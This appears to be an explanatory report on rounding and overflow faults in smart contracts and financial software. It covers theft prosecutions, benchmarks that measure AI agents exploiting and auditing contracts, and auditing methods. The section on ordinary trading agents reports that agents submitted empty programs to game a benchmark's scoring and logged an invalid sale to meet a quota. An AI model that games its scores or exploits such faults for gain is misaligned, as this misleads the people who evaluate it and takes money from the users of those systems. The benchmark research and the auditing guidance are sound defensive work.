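A simple search that judged each trade by its own profit would have had little to guide it through the first steps of this attack. Emptying a pool earns nothing until the later trades are complete. BlockSec also notes that the attacker did not make an immediate profit from the first transaction and withdrew the money in a second one, probably to make the theft harder to detect. A search in Super Mario 64 would similarly gain nothing during the twelve hours of building up speed. An attacker who already understood the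 fault could have designed the overall plan and used a program only to choose the amounts.

Trail of Bits argues that attackers have turned to arithmetic faults because easier ones have become scarce. This fits the rise in rounding thefts, but the company offers no direct evidence of the attackers' reasoning. The copycats' speed suggests that they used automated tools too, since copying a transaction is much easier than discovering a fault. None of these accounts attributes the discovery of the Balancer, KyberSwap or yETH fault to an AI agent, although researchers have since tested AI agents on past thefts.

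### Whether using the code as written is theft

Some people in the cryptocurrency industry argue that "code is law", meaning that a smart contract's code is the whole agreement between the exchange and its customers, so any transaction the code allows is legitimate. US prosecutors reject this view. In March 2026, when they charged a man over thefts from another exchange, US Attorney Jay Clayton stated that "stealing from a crypto exchange is stealing" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*).

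The KyberSwap case could test the argument, but the defendant has avoided trial. In early 2025, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian with a master's degree in mathematics. According to the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Charged in $65M Cryptocurrency Hacking Schemes*, he took about $65 million from KyberSwap and Indexed Finance, another cryptocurrency service. Prosecutors allege that he borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars in tokens and made deceptive trades, knowing the contracts would miscalculate important values.

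He faces five charges: wire fraud, unauthorized damage to a protected computer, attempted extortion, money laundering and conspiracy to launder money. The extortion charge concerns the aftermath of the KyberSwap theft. KyberSwap offered to let the attacker keep 10% of the money, but the attacker demanded complete control of KyberSwap in exchange for returning half.

Detektor's *Canadian Crypto Fugitive Slips Dragnet in Serbia, Surfaces in Bosnia* (2026) covers the case after the theft. The Netherlands issued a European arrest warrant for Medjedovic in December 2023, because Dutch prosecutors believed he had carried out the KyberSwap attack from a hotel in The Hague. Serbian police arrested him in 2024. He denied the accusations, and a court in Belgrade refused to extradite him. The court found that the Dutch had not sufficiently proved he was the attacker, and that the alleged crimes carried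 too light a sentence in Serbia to justify extradition.

Serbia released him in November 2024 after 105 days in custody. In January 2025 the Justice Department believed he was in Bosnia, where police later tried to arrest him. He was still free in January 2026, and no court has decided whether the KyberSwap trades were criminal.

Two other US cases, neither about rounding, had opposite outcomes in late 2026. In the first, which Clayton had announced, Jonathan Spalletta took about $53.3 million from the exchange Uranium Finance in 2021 by exploiting an error in how much its contract let customers withdraw. He had written about an earlier theft from the same exchange, "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it". Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* reports that his lawyers argued in court that the larger theft had not damaged the exchange. In October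 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict him of computer fraud and money laundering, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*.

The second case involved the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting automated traders on Ethereum. Their first trial ended without a verdict in 2025. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them on 16 November 2026. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, a false statement or deception that matters to the victim's decision, and Clarke ruled that prosecutors had not proved one. She described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment "with no terms of use". She ruled only on the crimes charged, not on whether the brothers' conduct was moral or broke some other law. She also compared the case with a 2022 exploit of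 the exchange Mango Markets, in which a conviction was reversed in 2025 on similar reasoning.

The two outcomes are compatible because the charges were different. Prosecutors can prove computer damage without proving that someone lied to a victim. Medjedovic faces both kinds of charge, so he could use Clarke's reasoning against the wire fraud charge but would still have to answer the computer damage charge. Prosecutors could also argue that his trades, unlike the brothers', were deceptive because they misrepresented supply and demand to the contracts.

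The extortion charge also depends partly on who had a right to the tokens. If the trades were lawful, offering to return half the tokens looks more like a hard bargain than a ransom demand. If they were theft, the attacker was demanding control of KyberSwap in exchange for returning some of its customers' own tokens.

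## Whether AI agents find such faults in financial systems

AI agents have found numeric faults in financial software when people told them to look. In October 2026, for example, news broke that an agent had found an integer overflow in the XRP Ledger, the blockchain behind the cryptocurrency XRP. The fault had gone unnoticed for about ten years. There is much less evidence on whether an agent would exploit such a fault unasked while buying or trading for a customer.

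Success depends on the agent's task. An attacking agent needs only one profitable fault. An auditing agent should report every fault, including those that aren't profitable by themselves. A shopping or trading agent might get its customer a better deal by using a fault, even though it isn't looking for one.

### Agents told to attack

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in a research program linked to Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave each agent a contract's code, a private copy of the blockchain, and an hour to write a program that made money. Each model had eight tries per contract. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

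The models may have read about some of these thefts during training, so the researchers also looked at the 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, so the total depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held.

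To exclude tiny gains, the benchmark counts an exploit only if the agent gains at least 0.1 ether or BNB, depending on the blockchain. A rounding fault that yields a fraction of a cent wouldn't count unless the agent found a way to enlarge the gain, as the Balancer attacker did. Xiao and colleagues mention the Balancer theft as an example of a smart contract exploit, but it took more than $120 million, so it can't be among the 19 exploits, which were worth $4.6 million in total.

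Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agents also searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known faults. Both found two new faults, which yielded $3,694 when exploited in simulation. In one contract, a function that should only have estimated a reward also paid it to anyone who called it. The other contract let anyone collect certain fees if a token's creator hadn't named a recipient. Neither fault involved rounding or overflow. Four days after the agents found the second fault, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

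Running GPT-5 on all 2,849 contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would have made a profit of $218. The expected profit from each contract is

pV − c,

where p is the chance of finding a fault, V is what the fault is worth and c is the cost of running the agent. Here c was $1.22 and V averaged $1,847, so the attacker would break even by finding one fault in every 1,514 contracts. GPT-5 found one in about 1,425. That is a thin margin, but the amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which came out about six months apart. If the cost per contract fell by as much, one fault in about 4,400 contracts would be enough.

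The closest published count of numeric cases comes from *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark that draws on the same public collection of thefts. *CyberChainBench* classified 541 thefts by cause and attributed 32% to accounting errors. This category includes overflow, rounding errors and lost precision, but also wrong fee formulas and broken business rules, so numeric faults probably caused well under a third of the thefts.

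### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

Newer tests give very different results for how well agents attack. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark, built with the investment firm Paradigm, of 117 serious faults from 40 past audits. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated its tests with more models and added 22 real thefts that happened after the models came out. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, updated SCONE-bench with 12 exploits reported in 2026.

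| Test | What agents had to exploit | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February 2026 | Faults from past audits, on a simplified blockchain | GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 recent thefts | No success in 110 attempts |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 exploits from 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, for $35 million |
| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 past thefts, with the type and location of the fault provided | GPT-5.5 averaged 43.7% of the original profit |

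Mythos Preview was newer and stronger than the five models that Peng and colleagues tested, which explains part of the difference. The test conditions probably explain some of it too. SCONE-bench gives the agent the contract's code and token balances, plus a million units of the blockchain's currency to spend. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and prepare the tokens for the attack themselves. They had six hours but spent most of that time reading code and checking balances without settling on a plan. Each agent also had only one try, while SCONE-bench counts a success in any of eight.

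Although all 110 attempts failed, the agents could recognize some of the faults. The best one, Claude Opus 4.6, detected 13 of the 20 faults on which the researchers could grade it. Peng and colleagues also cite a result from EVMbench in which hints from people raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. An attacker who already understands a fault could therefore have much more success with an agent than these unaided attempts suggest.

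One of Cheng and colleagues' 12 cases, Truebit, was a numeric fault in which an integer overflow made a token far too cheap. Of the Claude models they tested, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit it. This is direct evidence that an AI agent can profit from an overflow, although it comes from a single case in a simulation.

Other results suggest that arithmetic faults are harder for agents than many other kinds. *EvoPoC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write exploits, and analyzes three cases in which it failed, two of which involved arithmetic. In one, the system missed an edge-case fault in the arithmetic for creating and destroying tokens. In the other, it produced an unfair exchange rate but couldn't make a profit, because it couldn't determine whether the problem was an arithmetic error or price manipulation.

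Every agent that Huang and colleagues tested mistook some accounting errors for price manipulation, and this was the most common mistake agents made about the cause of a theft. The mistake is understandable because a rounding error can become profitable by changing a price. But someone who repaired only the price calculation might leave the rounding error in place.

### Agents told to audit

The XRP Ledger case is strong evidence that an agent can find an overflow in a live financial system. *XRPL patched bug that could have minted 18 trillion XRP* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that an AI agent found the fault and that developers fixed it in three days. *XRP Ledger Patches Flaw That Threatened Its Fixed Supply* (Jones, 2026) says the fault was in the part of the ledger that runs its exchange. An attacker could have created XRP and spent it without paying. No one is known to have exploited the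 fault before researchers reported it.

The 18 trillion figure matches the limit of an unsigned 64-bit integer, a common number format. Such an integer can hold values up to about 18.4 billion billion. The XRP Ledger counts money in millionths of an XRP, so the limit is about 18.4 trillion XRP. The total supply is supposed to stay at or below 100 billion XRP, so a single transaction could have created 184 times that amount.

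Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, paid $250,000 for the report. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT considered this too low, according to *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug* (Daodu, 2026). The reward was still more than 140 times the $1,738 that Xiao and colleagues spent per faulty contract. Rewards of this size can make it profitable to search for faults and report them, although an agent might have to examine many systems before finding one that earns a reward.

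AI also found numeric faults in CIRCL, an experimental cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven confirmed faults, two of them in code for threshold signatures. Threshold signature schemes split a secret key among several people, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign a message. CIRCL isn't a payment system, but some cryptocurrency services protect their funds with such signatures.

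To split the key, the program has to raise each person's number to various powers. Cryptography needs exact whole numbers, but CIRCL calculated the powers in double precision, which can't store every whole number above 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion. For example, 7^19 is 11,398,895,185,373,143, but double precision can store only even numbers at that size, so the result is off by at least 1. Such a small error would not matter in a physics simulation, but here it gives someone the wrong share of the key. The signature may then fail, or the shares may look correct but not reconstruct the key.

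The other report covered two faults in the code that combines the shares. With about 21 participants, a product could exceed the limit of a 64-bit integer and wrap around. The program also divided too early and dropped the remainder. In one of Chaliasos and Pham's examples, it should have calculated 120 × 15 / 8 = 225, but it divided 15 by 8 first, kept only the 1, and got 120.

Claude Opus 4.6 found both faults using instructions written by experts at zkSecurity, the auditing company where Chaliasos and Pham work. The company's AI auditor, zkao, later reproduced them. People at zkSecurity still had to confirm that each fault was real, check whether anyone could exploit it, simplify the demonstration where necessary and report the fault to Cloudflare.

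They also couldn't rely on the AI to judge how serious a fault was. The AI rated the loss of precision critical, while Cloudflare rated it low because it was unlikely to occur. The AI's rating was higher than Cloudflare's for four of the seven faults, lower for one and the same for two. Cloudflare's ratings aren't a perfect standard, because they reflect the risk to its own services, and another company using the same code could face a greater risk.

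Checking possible faults takes much more human work than searching for them. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptography projects and found over a thousand possible faults, and an expert had to check each one before reporting it. Chaliasos and Pham call this checking the biggest bottleneck. The company sells zkao, so it has a reason to publicize its successes, but it also acknowledges that its AI auditors have missed faults that people later found.

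Rounding direction seems especially easy to miss. Peng and colleagues ran 26 combinations of models, tools and settings on EVMbench, and none found a flaw in a project called Abracadabra that depended on whether the code rounded a product up or down. But on the recent thefts, all or nearly all agents detected a multiplication that could overflow, the same kind of fault as in the BeautyChain token.

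The difference probably comes from how much an auditor has to know. A multiplication without an overflow check looks suspicious wherever it appears, and programmers have written about the danger for years. But rounding down is correct when a contract pays a customer and wrong when it charges one. *Knowledge Over Parameters* (2026) gives an example in which a language model correctly applies general rules, such as not dividing before multiplying, but overlooks the particular rounding that would make deposits safe because none of those rules covers it.

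Scores for auditing also fall on newer cases. In CyberChainBench, Claude Opus 4.7 identified the type and location of the fault in 36.3% of thefts from before 2025, but only 20.9% of those from 2025 onward. Its score for exploiting faults fell much less, from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that models had read about many of the older thefts, and that this helps more with recognizing a fault than with writing a working exploit.

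OpenAI found that agents did best when told to attack, because they had a clear goal and could keep trying until they had taken all the money. When told to audit, they sometimes stopped after finding one fault. An auditing agent can't check an account balance to see whether another fault remains. When an agent reports a fault that isn't in the human auditors' findings, EVMbench also provides no reliable way to determine whether it is a false alarm or a real fault they missed.

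The benchmark's answer key may also contain errors. OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed EVMbench and concluded that nobody could exploit at least four of the faults the benchmark labels as high-severity. An agent that correctly ignored them would lose points. Four errors among 117 faults would not change the overall results much, although OpenZeppelin describes other problems with the method. OpenZeppelin and BlockSec, where one of Peng's co-authors works, both sell audits, so they have a commercial interest in showing that human auditors are still necessary.

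### Agents doing ordinary buying and trading

Agents in SCONE-bench, EVMbench and CyberChainBench have instructions to exploit, find or repair faults, so these benchmarks don't test whether agents find faults during ordinary use. This also applies to the EVMbench faults from the audit of Tempo, a blockchain designed for payments of a kind that OpenAI expects agents to make more often. A direct test would give an agent a job such as exchanging $100 for euros on a system that rounds every conversion to the nearest cent, without mentioning rounding in the instructions.

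In the currency example from ACROS Security, someone who converts $100 one cent at a time receives €100 instead of about €77. An agent that compared methods by euros received would prefer the one-cent conversions. As in the toy example, this wouldn't require recognizing the fault. But the agent would need a reason to try such small amounts. A trading agent might have one, because traders often split large orders to get better prices.

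There is some evidence that agents take advantage of gaps in how they are scored without being told to. An early version of CyberChainBench gave an agent 0.3 points out of 1 for any program that compiled. Huang and colleagues report that agents submitted empty programs to collect these points without attempting the exploit. In earlier tests, agents behaved similarly, for example by logging an invalid sale to meet a sales quota.

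CyberChainBench also showed that agents can take a useless shortcut because of poor work, not only to raise a score. When asked to repair a contract, some agents made it reject every transaction, which blocked legitimate customers as well as the thief. The researchers changed the scoring to give no credit for repairs that blocked normal transactions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked the theft in 98.9% of cases and passed the full test in only 1.1%.

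These tests make it plausible that a shopping or trading agent would use a rounding gain if it came across one, but they don't show how often that would happen. The empty programs succeeded because of a mistake in the scoring rules, and a rounding gain would be harder to notice. An agent might also recognize that using the gain is unfair and avoid it, or tell the customer first.

Safety measures may work differently here than in the attack tests. Huang and colleagues turned off safety filters where possible to measure what the models could do. Some of those models might refuse an ordinary customer's request to attack a contract. But a request to exchange $100 contains nothing for a filter to block, because any problem would come from how the agent carried it out.

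### Why agents might find more of these gaps

The main argument that agents will find numeric gaps is that they can make many attempts for little money. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, argues that even unreliable AI can change which targets are worth attacking. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. Attacking a small service may therefore be worthwhile if it takes a few dollars of computing instead of weeks of an expert's time.

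However, attempts by similar models aren't fully independent. All 26 combinations missed the rounding flaw in Abracadabra, and running each again might not have helped. Xiao and colleagues also found that extra attempts helped newer models less than older ones, which they attribute to the newer models finding the best approach sooner.

Agents may have an advantage over the simpler optimizers in earlier cases because a language model can read the code and plan steps that earn nothing at first, like those at the start of the Balancer attack. In CyberChainBench, agents typically made many calls to the model without earning anything, then took nearly all the available money within a few more calls once they had worked out the fault.

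An agent also gets a clear score by checking its balance after each attempt, whereas someone grading GPU code has to choose a tolerance and a reference. But until an attempt makes some money, the agent can't use its balance to tell one failed idea from another.

Crypto thefts became more frequent in 2026. Chaliasos cites the security company PeckShield, which counted 16 in January and a record 50 in August. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's, so the average theft was worth less than $3 million. This fits the argument that attackers now find smaller targets worthwhile. But the counts don't show how many attackers used AI or how many thefts exploited numeric faults.

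### Why banks and payment companies are harder targets

Most of this evidence comes from smart contracts, which are unusually convenient for an automated attacker.

| What helps an attacker | Smart contract on a public blockchain | Bank or payment company |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the code | Anyone can read at least the machine code | The code is private |
| Practicing | On an exact private copy | On live accounts, which keep records |
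| Repeating a small gain | Many trades can fit in one transaction | Fees and limits usually apply |
| Keeping the money | Reversal is rare and often needs special powers | The company can often block or reverse payments |

The chance to practice may be the most important difference. In SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench, an agent could run an attack on a copy of the blockchain, see how it failed and try again at no risk. A bank doesn't give customers a copy of its systems. An agent that tried unusual amounts on a real account would leave a record of each attempt, and a bank that watches for large numbers of tiny transactions could stop it early.

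Private code is also harder to study. About a fifth of the cases in CyberChainBench had no published source code, but the agents could still translate the contract's machine code into a more readable form. Xiao and colleagues expect agents to examine private software too as they get better at working out how programs behave. Agents are more likely to be able to examine an app that people install on their own devices than a ledger that runs only on a bank's computers.

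Fees and transaction limits reduce the profit an agent can make from a fault. At the maximum gain of half a cent per transaction, an agent would need 347,600 transactions to recover the $1,738 that Xiao and colleagues spent per faulty contract. That would take almost a year with a limit of 1,000 transactions a day, and a fee of half a cent per transaction would eliminate the gain.

Using a language model for every transaction would also cost too much. Even the cheapest agents in CyberChainBench cost about 5 cents to examine one contract, ten times the maximum gain from rounding one transaction to the nearest cent. An agent would have to write an ordinary program to repeat the transaction, as a human attacker would. An agent already doing a job for a customer would not have to recover the cost of a search, but it would still need hundreds of transactions to gain a few dollars.

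Reconciliation is a less certain protection. It should expose money created by an overflow, because the totals no longer match. But if a bank correctly applies a rounding rule that favors the customer, its records will still agree. To detect the exploit, the bank would have to notice that one customer had gained from rounding far more often than chance would explain.

Some rounding rules are also easy to discover without seeing the code. Furtunã inferred one from the number of decimal places in a bank's balances and exchange rates, and the rules for euro conversions and reverse share splits were published.

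An ordinary trading agent may therefore be most likely to profit from rounding in a reverse split. In the earlier 1-for-20 example, buying a single share gains about $9.50, more than a typical agent would cost to run. An agent told to look for good investments could find the opportunity by reading the announcement, and it would not need extra accounts or thousands of trades to profit. But if many customers' agents read the same announcement and each bought one share, the company could face a surge of new shareholders like the one at Upexi, even if no one coordinated the purchases.

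## How auditors look for rounding and range faults

People and AI agents use much the same methods to audit code for numeric faults. They usually read the code first, then test it on generated inputs, and then use slower methods on the parts that still look risky.

A small investment fund makes a useful example. It stores everything in whole numbers. Customers deposit money in exchange for shares and later return the shares for money:

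shares issued = deposit × total shares / total assets

payment = shares returned × total assets / total shares.

Both divisions can leave a fraction, so the program has to round.

### Listing every risky operation

The auditor first lists every place where the code divides, converts a value to another unit or format, or compares two values. For each, the auditor notes the smallest and largest possible inputs, the rounding direction and who gains the remainder. In the fund, both results should round down, which leaves the fraction with the other shareholders. The deposit formula also fails if total assets are zero, and its multiplication could overflow before the division reduces the product.

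The rounding direction also matters inside a formula. To keep a/b from coming out too high, for example, a program must round a down and b up. In 2023 Trail of Bits released a free tool, roundme, that helps work out the right direction for each operation.

In *NumScout*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) searched 1,199 audit reports for numeric defects other than ordinary overflow. They found 109 that described specific defects and sorted the common ones into five types.

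| Defect | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Division inside a condition | Losing the fraction makes the program take the wrong branch |
| Division before multiplication | The multiplication magnifies the lost fraction |
| Small amounts left behind | The parts of a payout don't add up to the whole, and the rest stays locked in the contract |
| Exchange errors | A customer pays or receives the wrong number of tokens |
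| Wrong rounding direction | The wrong party gains the fraction |

In their example of the first type, a contract sells tokens to anyone who sends more than 3 ether. If a customer sends 3.5, the contract rounds it down to 3 and refuses the sale. The customer may lose the money if the contract doesn't return it.

Chen and colleagues also built a program that looks for these patterns. It flagged 1,774 of 6,617 widely used contracts, or 27%. When they checked a random sample by hand, 89.7% of the program's reports were correct. That figure doesn't count defects the program missed, and a correct report doesn't mean that anyone could profit from the defect. The auditors had rated 12 of the cases in the audit reports as high severity, 33 as medium and 75 as low.

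Auditors need a similar list for range faults. *Defending the Peg* (2026) points out that overflow is still common in older Solidity contracts and in newer ones whose developers turned off the automatic checks. The list has to include the compiler version and every place where a developer turned off a check.

Trail of Bits considers the usual rule of rounding in the system's favour insufficient, so it wants developers to list all their invariants about rounding and lost precision, starting at the design stage, and explain why each should hold. This takes expert time, and the list can go out of date when developers change other parts of the code, as happened at Balancer.

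### Testing invariants with random operations

Auditors then turn the invariants into automatic tests. A fuzzer runs long random sequences of deposits, withdrawals and trades, and checks after each one that every invariant still holds.

Suppose the fund has 3,100 units of money and 1,000 shares, so each share is worth 3.1 units. The programmer's one mistake is that the fund rounds the number of shares it issues to the nearest whole number instead of down. The table shows what happens if a customer makes a deposit and immediately withdraws it.

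| Deposit | Exact number of shares | Shares issued | Payment | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1 | 3 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2 | 6 | +1 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The gains and losses cancel, so a test of the average would pass. Basic accounting tests would also pass, because the customers' shares add up to the recorded total and the fund's money equals deposits minus withdrawals. But an invariant that no one can withdraw more than they just deposited fails as soon as the fuzzer tries a deposit of 2. The extra unit comes from the other shareholders, and repeating the deposit and withdrawal 100 times takes 100 units, or 3.2% of the fund.

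A fuzzer that tried only deposits of 10,000 or more would never find the fault, because no deposit above 1,533 units produces a gain in this fund. A customer with such a large holding bears much of the loss from the extra fraction of a share. The fund's size also matters. If it had only 31 units and 10 shares, a deposit of 2 would still gain one unit, but that unit would be 3.2% of the fund. The fuzzer should therefore try both tiny and huge values for deposits and balances.

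Rounding down removes the gain but creates a smaller problem. A deposit of 2 now buys no shares, and the fund keeps the money. The program should reject deposits too small to buy a share.

Trail of Bits considers fuzzing the most effective way to test such invariants, but warns that a one-unit error can look harmless when the fuzzer first finds it. Before dismissing the error, the auditor should try nearly empty pools and unusual settings.

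A fuzzer can only check the invariants that someone has written. Mutation testing can expose gaps in the tests by making small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing "round down" with "round to nearest" in the fund. If all the tests still pass, they can't detect that mistake. The tests also need maintenance. Trail of Bits often sees developers write tests and then neglect them, so that after an update the tests no longer show whether a function rounds the right way.

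Much of the work in fuzzing is preparation. *Human Side of Smart Contract Fuzzing* (2025) scored people on seven parts of the job, including choosing which functions to test, writing the code that calls them, creating a correct starting state, writing a correct invariant and interpreting the output. Newer tools are designed to reduce this work. For example, *Capturing Monetarily Exploitable Vulnerability in Smart Contracts via Auditor Knowledge-Learning Fuzzing* (2026) describes a fuzzer that uses machine learning and auditors' knowledge to concentrate on faults an attacker could profit from.

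### Comparing with more precise arithmetic

An auditor can also run the same calculation more accurately and compare the results. For the fund, exact fractions show that a deposit of 2 should buy 20/31 of a share. The program issued a whole share, so it rounded up when it should have rounded down.

Floating-point programs are harder to check because many functions, such as square roots and sines, give results that can't be written as exact fractions. Tools usually run each operation a second time with more digits. Kulkarni and Panchekha (2025), in *Mixing Condition Numbers and Oracles for Accurate Floating-point Debugging*, report that successive tools cut the slowdown from 574 times to 111 and then to about 12. The fastest stores each value as two double-precision numbers, with the second holding the rounding error of the first.

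The faster reference is less reliable. For very large x, √(x + 1) and √x are almost equal, and calculating their difference correctly can require thousands of binary digits. The pair doesn't have that many, so the reference makes the same mistake as the program and the comparison shows no error. The pair also has no more range than an ordinary double-precision number, so it overflows when the program does.

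Kulkarni and Panchekha's tool avoids both problems. It calculates each operation's condition number, the factor by which the operation magnifies earlier errors, instead of comparing two answers. For numbers outside the normal range, it stores the logarithm. For example, when x is 10^300, √(1 + x²) is also about 10^300, but the program returns infinity because x² is 10^600, which overflows. The base-2 logarithm of 10^600 is about 1,993, so the tool can continue the calculation and show that the program's answer is wrong.

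On 546 difficult test calculations, the tool found 96.1% of the errors, and 80% of its warnings were correct. Comparison with the paired numbers found 65.4% of the errors, and 56.5% of its warnings were correct.

Rerunning a calculation in more precise arithmetic can't expose a wrong formula, because the rerun uses the same formula. It also doesn't remove discretization error. A short test can miss an error that takes hours to build up. During the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot missile failed to intercept an incoming missile, and 28 people died. *A Genetic Algorithm for Detecting Significant Floating-Point Inaccuracies* (2015), by Zou, Wang and colleagues, attributes the failure to rounding errors that accumulated while the system was tracking.

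### Using search to find the inputs

Comparing two results helps only if the auditor tries an input that causes a large error. Robert Feldt, whose evolved brake controllers exploited a fault in their simulator, proposed using evolution to find such inputs deliberately. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers later recognized this as important early work in search-based software engineering.

Feldt's 2002 system evolved sequences of tests that made a program behave in new ways. A developer then judged whether each new behavior was correct, and these judgments guided the rest of the search. The developer doesn't have to know the right answers in advance, but has to spend time judging the behaviors. In a case study, Feldt reported that the system found faults in both a program and its specification.

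In an earlier experiment, Feldt tested 400 evolved brake controllers on the same 10,000 simulated landings and mapped where they failed. Some failures clustered around particular combinations of weight and speed because the specification limited the force on the aircraft's hook only at those points. Feldt suggested asking the client whether this was intended. The map may also have reflected the limitations of evolved programs, which might fail on landings that human-written code would handle.

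In a later industrial evaluation, cited in *Tester Interactivity makes a Difference in Search-Based Software Testing* (2015), a search system guided by its users found test cases that manual testers had not created.

Zou and colleagues used evolutionary search to find floating-point errors. They show why these errors are hard to find with a short function that should return 1 for every input. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result can be as high as 1.0039, but errors close to that size occur only when the input's absolute value is between 0.0004874 and 0.0004883. Any single input runs the whole function, so one test reaches 100% code coverage even if it misses these errors.

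In a small study of four functions, large errors depended on both the exponent and the significant digits. At most 0.1% of exponents gave errors within a factor of 100 of the largest, compared with at least 28% of digit patterns. An algorithm based on this finding evolves the exponent and chooses the digits at random.

The researchers tested the search method on 154 functions from the GNU Scientific Library, a widely used collection of mathematical programs. Measuring the error made the program several hundred times slower, so each search could try only 200 inputs, which took about a minute.

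| Search method | Functions on which it found the largest error | Potential problems found |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 11 | 5 |
| Standard genetic algorithm | 24 | 7 |
| Zou and colleagues' algorithm | 105 | 18 |

The methods tied on the other 14 functions. Zou and colleagues counted a potential problem only if the error was at least 0.1% and more than ten times the function's own error estimate. No one had reported any of the 18 as a bug.

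Newer methods are much faster. Tan and colleagues replaced evolutionary search with Newton's method and needed an average of 0.013 seconds for each function in which they found a bug. Of the inputs they reported, 97.8% caused large errors. The best earlier tool reported more inputs, 380 compared with 219, but many were redundant, including 62 that triggered a single bug in one function. Auditors comparing such tools should count distinct bugs, since one change may fix all 62 cases.

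Auditors can also search smart contracts for patterns seen in past thefts. *DeFiScreener* (2026) compares new code with the functions and sequences of calls that attackers used in 207 real incidents. It detected 98.55% of the attacks in its main test, and 84.3% of its warnings were correct. In a test meant to represent previously unknown attacks, it found 14 of 17. These figures cover attacks of all kinds, so they don't show how well it finds rounding faults.

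With any of these tools, a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the code is free of faults.

### Proving that no input fails

Formal verification aims to prove that a property holds for every possible input. For the fund, a short proof is enough. Let T be the total assets, S the total shares, a the deposit and s the number of shares issued. If the fund rounds s down, then s ≤ aS/T, so sT ≤ aS. Adding as to both sides gives

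s(T + a) ≤ a(S + s).

Dividing by S + s shows that the payment, which is at most s(T + a)/(S + s), can't exceed a. So no customer can gain by depositing and immediately withdrawing, whatever the size of the deposit or the fund. The proof doesn't cover other sequences of operations. It also assumes that the multiplications never overflow, which someone must check before relying on the proof for the real program.

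The Balancer theft showed that a proof can miss a fault if auditors choose the wrong properties to prove. Certora, a formal verification company, examined Balancer's stable pools in 2022. Its *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) reports that the company proved two properties: customers' pool tokens could never add up to more than the recorded total, and nobody could create pool tokens without increasing the pool's assets. The faulty version of the fund has both properties, yet its customers can still take money from one another.

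Certora later identified two properties that would have caught the Balancer fault:

- Exchanging one token for another and then back must never yield more than the customer started with.
- No operation may reduce the value of a pool token.

Both would catch the fault in the fund, but the second would catch it sooner, because a deposit of 2 immediately lowers the share value from 3.1 to about 3.099. The second would also catch a deposit of 3, which lowers the share value slightly but doesn't give the customer a whole unit of profit.

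Certora chose these properties with hindsight, but it says it routinely proves similar ones for other financial systems. Even so, its software might not have been able to prove them for the real Balancer pools. In 2022 Certora had replaced some of the pools' mathematics with simpler versions, which it acknowledges can hide small rounding errors that build up. It has since checked the first property for Balancer's newer system, but only on simplified pools, because the complete calculation was too complex. Certora and Balancer used additional tests where the proofs could not cover the whole calculation.

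Neural-network verifiers that ignore rounding can miss faults that rounding causes. Trail of Bits recommends fuzzing the parts that a formal model leaves out or simplifies. The fuzzer runs the actual code, although it can't try every input.

### Limiting the damage from unknown faults

Some controls work even if nobody has found the fault. A fee is the simplest, but it has to be larger than the most valuable rounding error. In the fund, a fee of one unit per withdrawal would cancel the gain while a share is worth 3.1 units. If a share were worth 100 units, a customer could deposit 51, receive a whole share and withdraw 99. The fund would then need a fee of at least 48 units to cancel the gain. A percentage fee can also fail, since 0.1% of 51 units is 0.051 units, which becomes zero if the program rounds down.

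A minimum deposit is of limited use here, because deposits as large as 1,533 can still be profitable. A minimum pool balance is more useful against faults like Balancer's. If the pool cancels any trade that would leave fewer than a million of the smallest units, a one-unit error can be at most 0.0001% of the balance. For ether, a million units are worth far less than a cent, so keeping them in the pool costs almost nothing.

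The program can also enforce an invariant while it runs. After each operation, the fund could check that the value of a share had not fallen, and cancel the operation if it had. Comparing two products instead of dividing avoids another rounding error. Suppose a deposit of 2 changes the fund from 3,100 units and 1,000 shares to 3,102 units and 1,001 shares. The new assets times the old number of shares is 3,102,000, which is less than the old assets times the new number, 3,103,100, so the value of a share has fallen and the fund cancels the deposit. The check adds some computation to every operation, and the products must not overflow.

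Reconciliation would miss this fault, as it can at a bank, because the fund's totals always agree.

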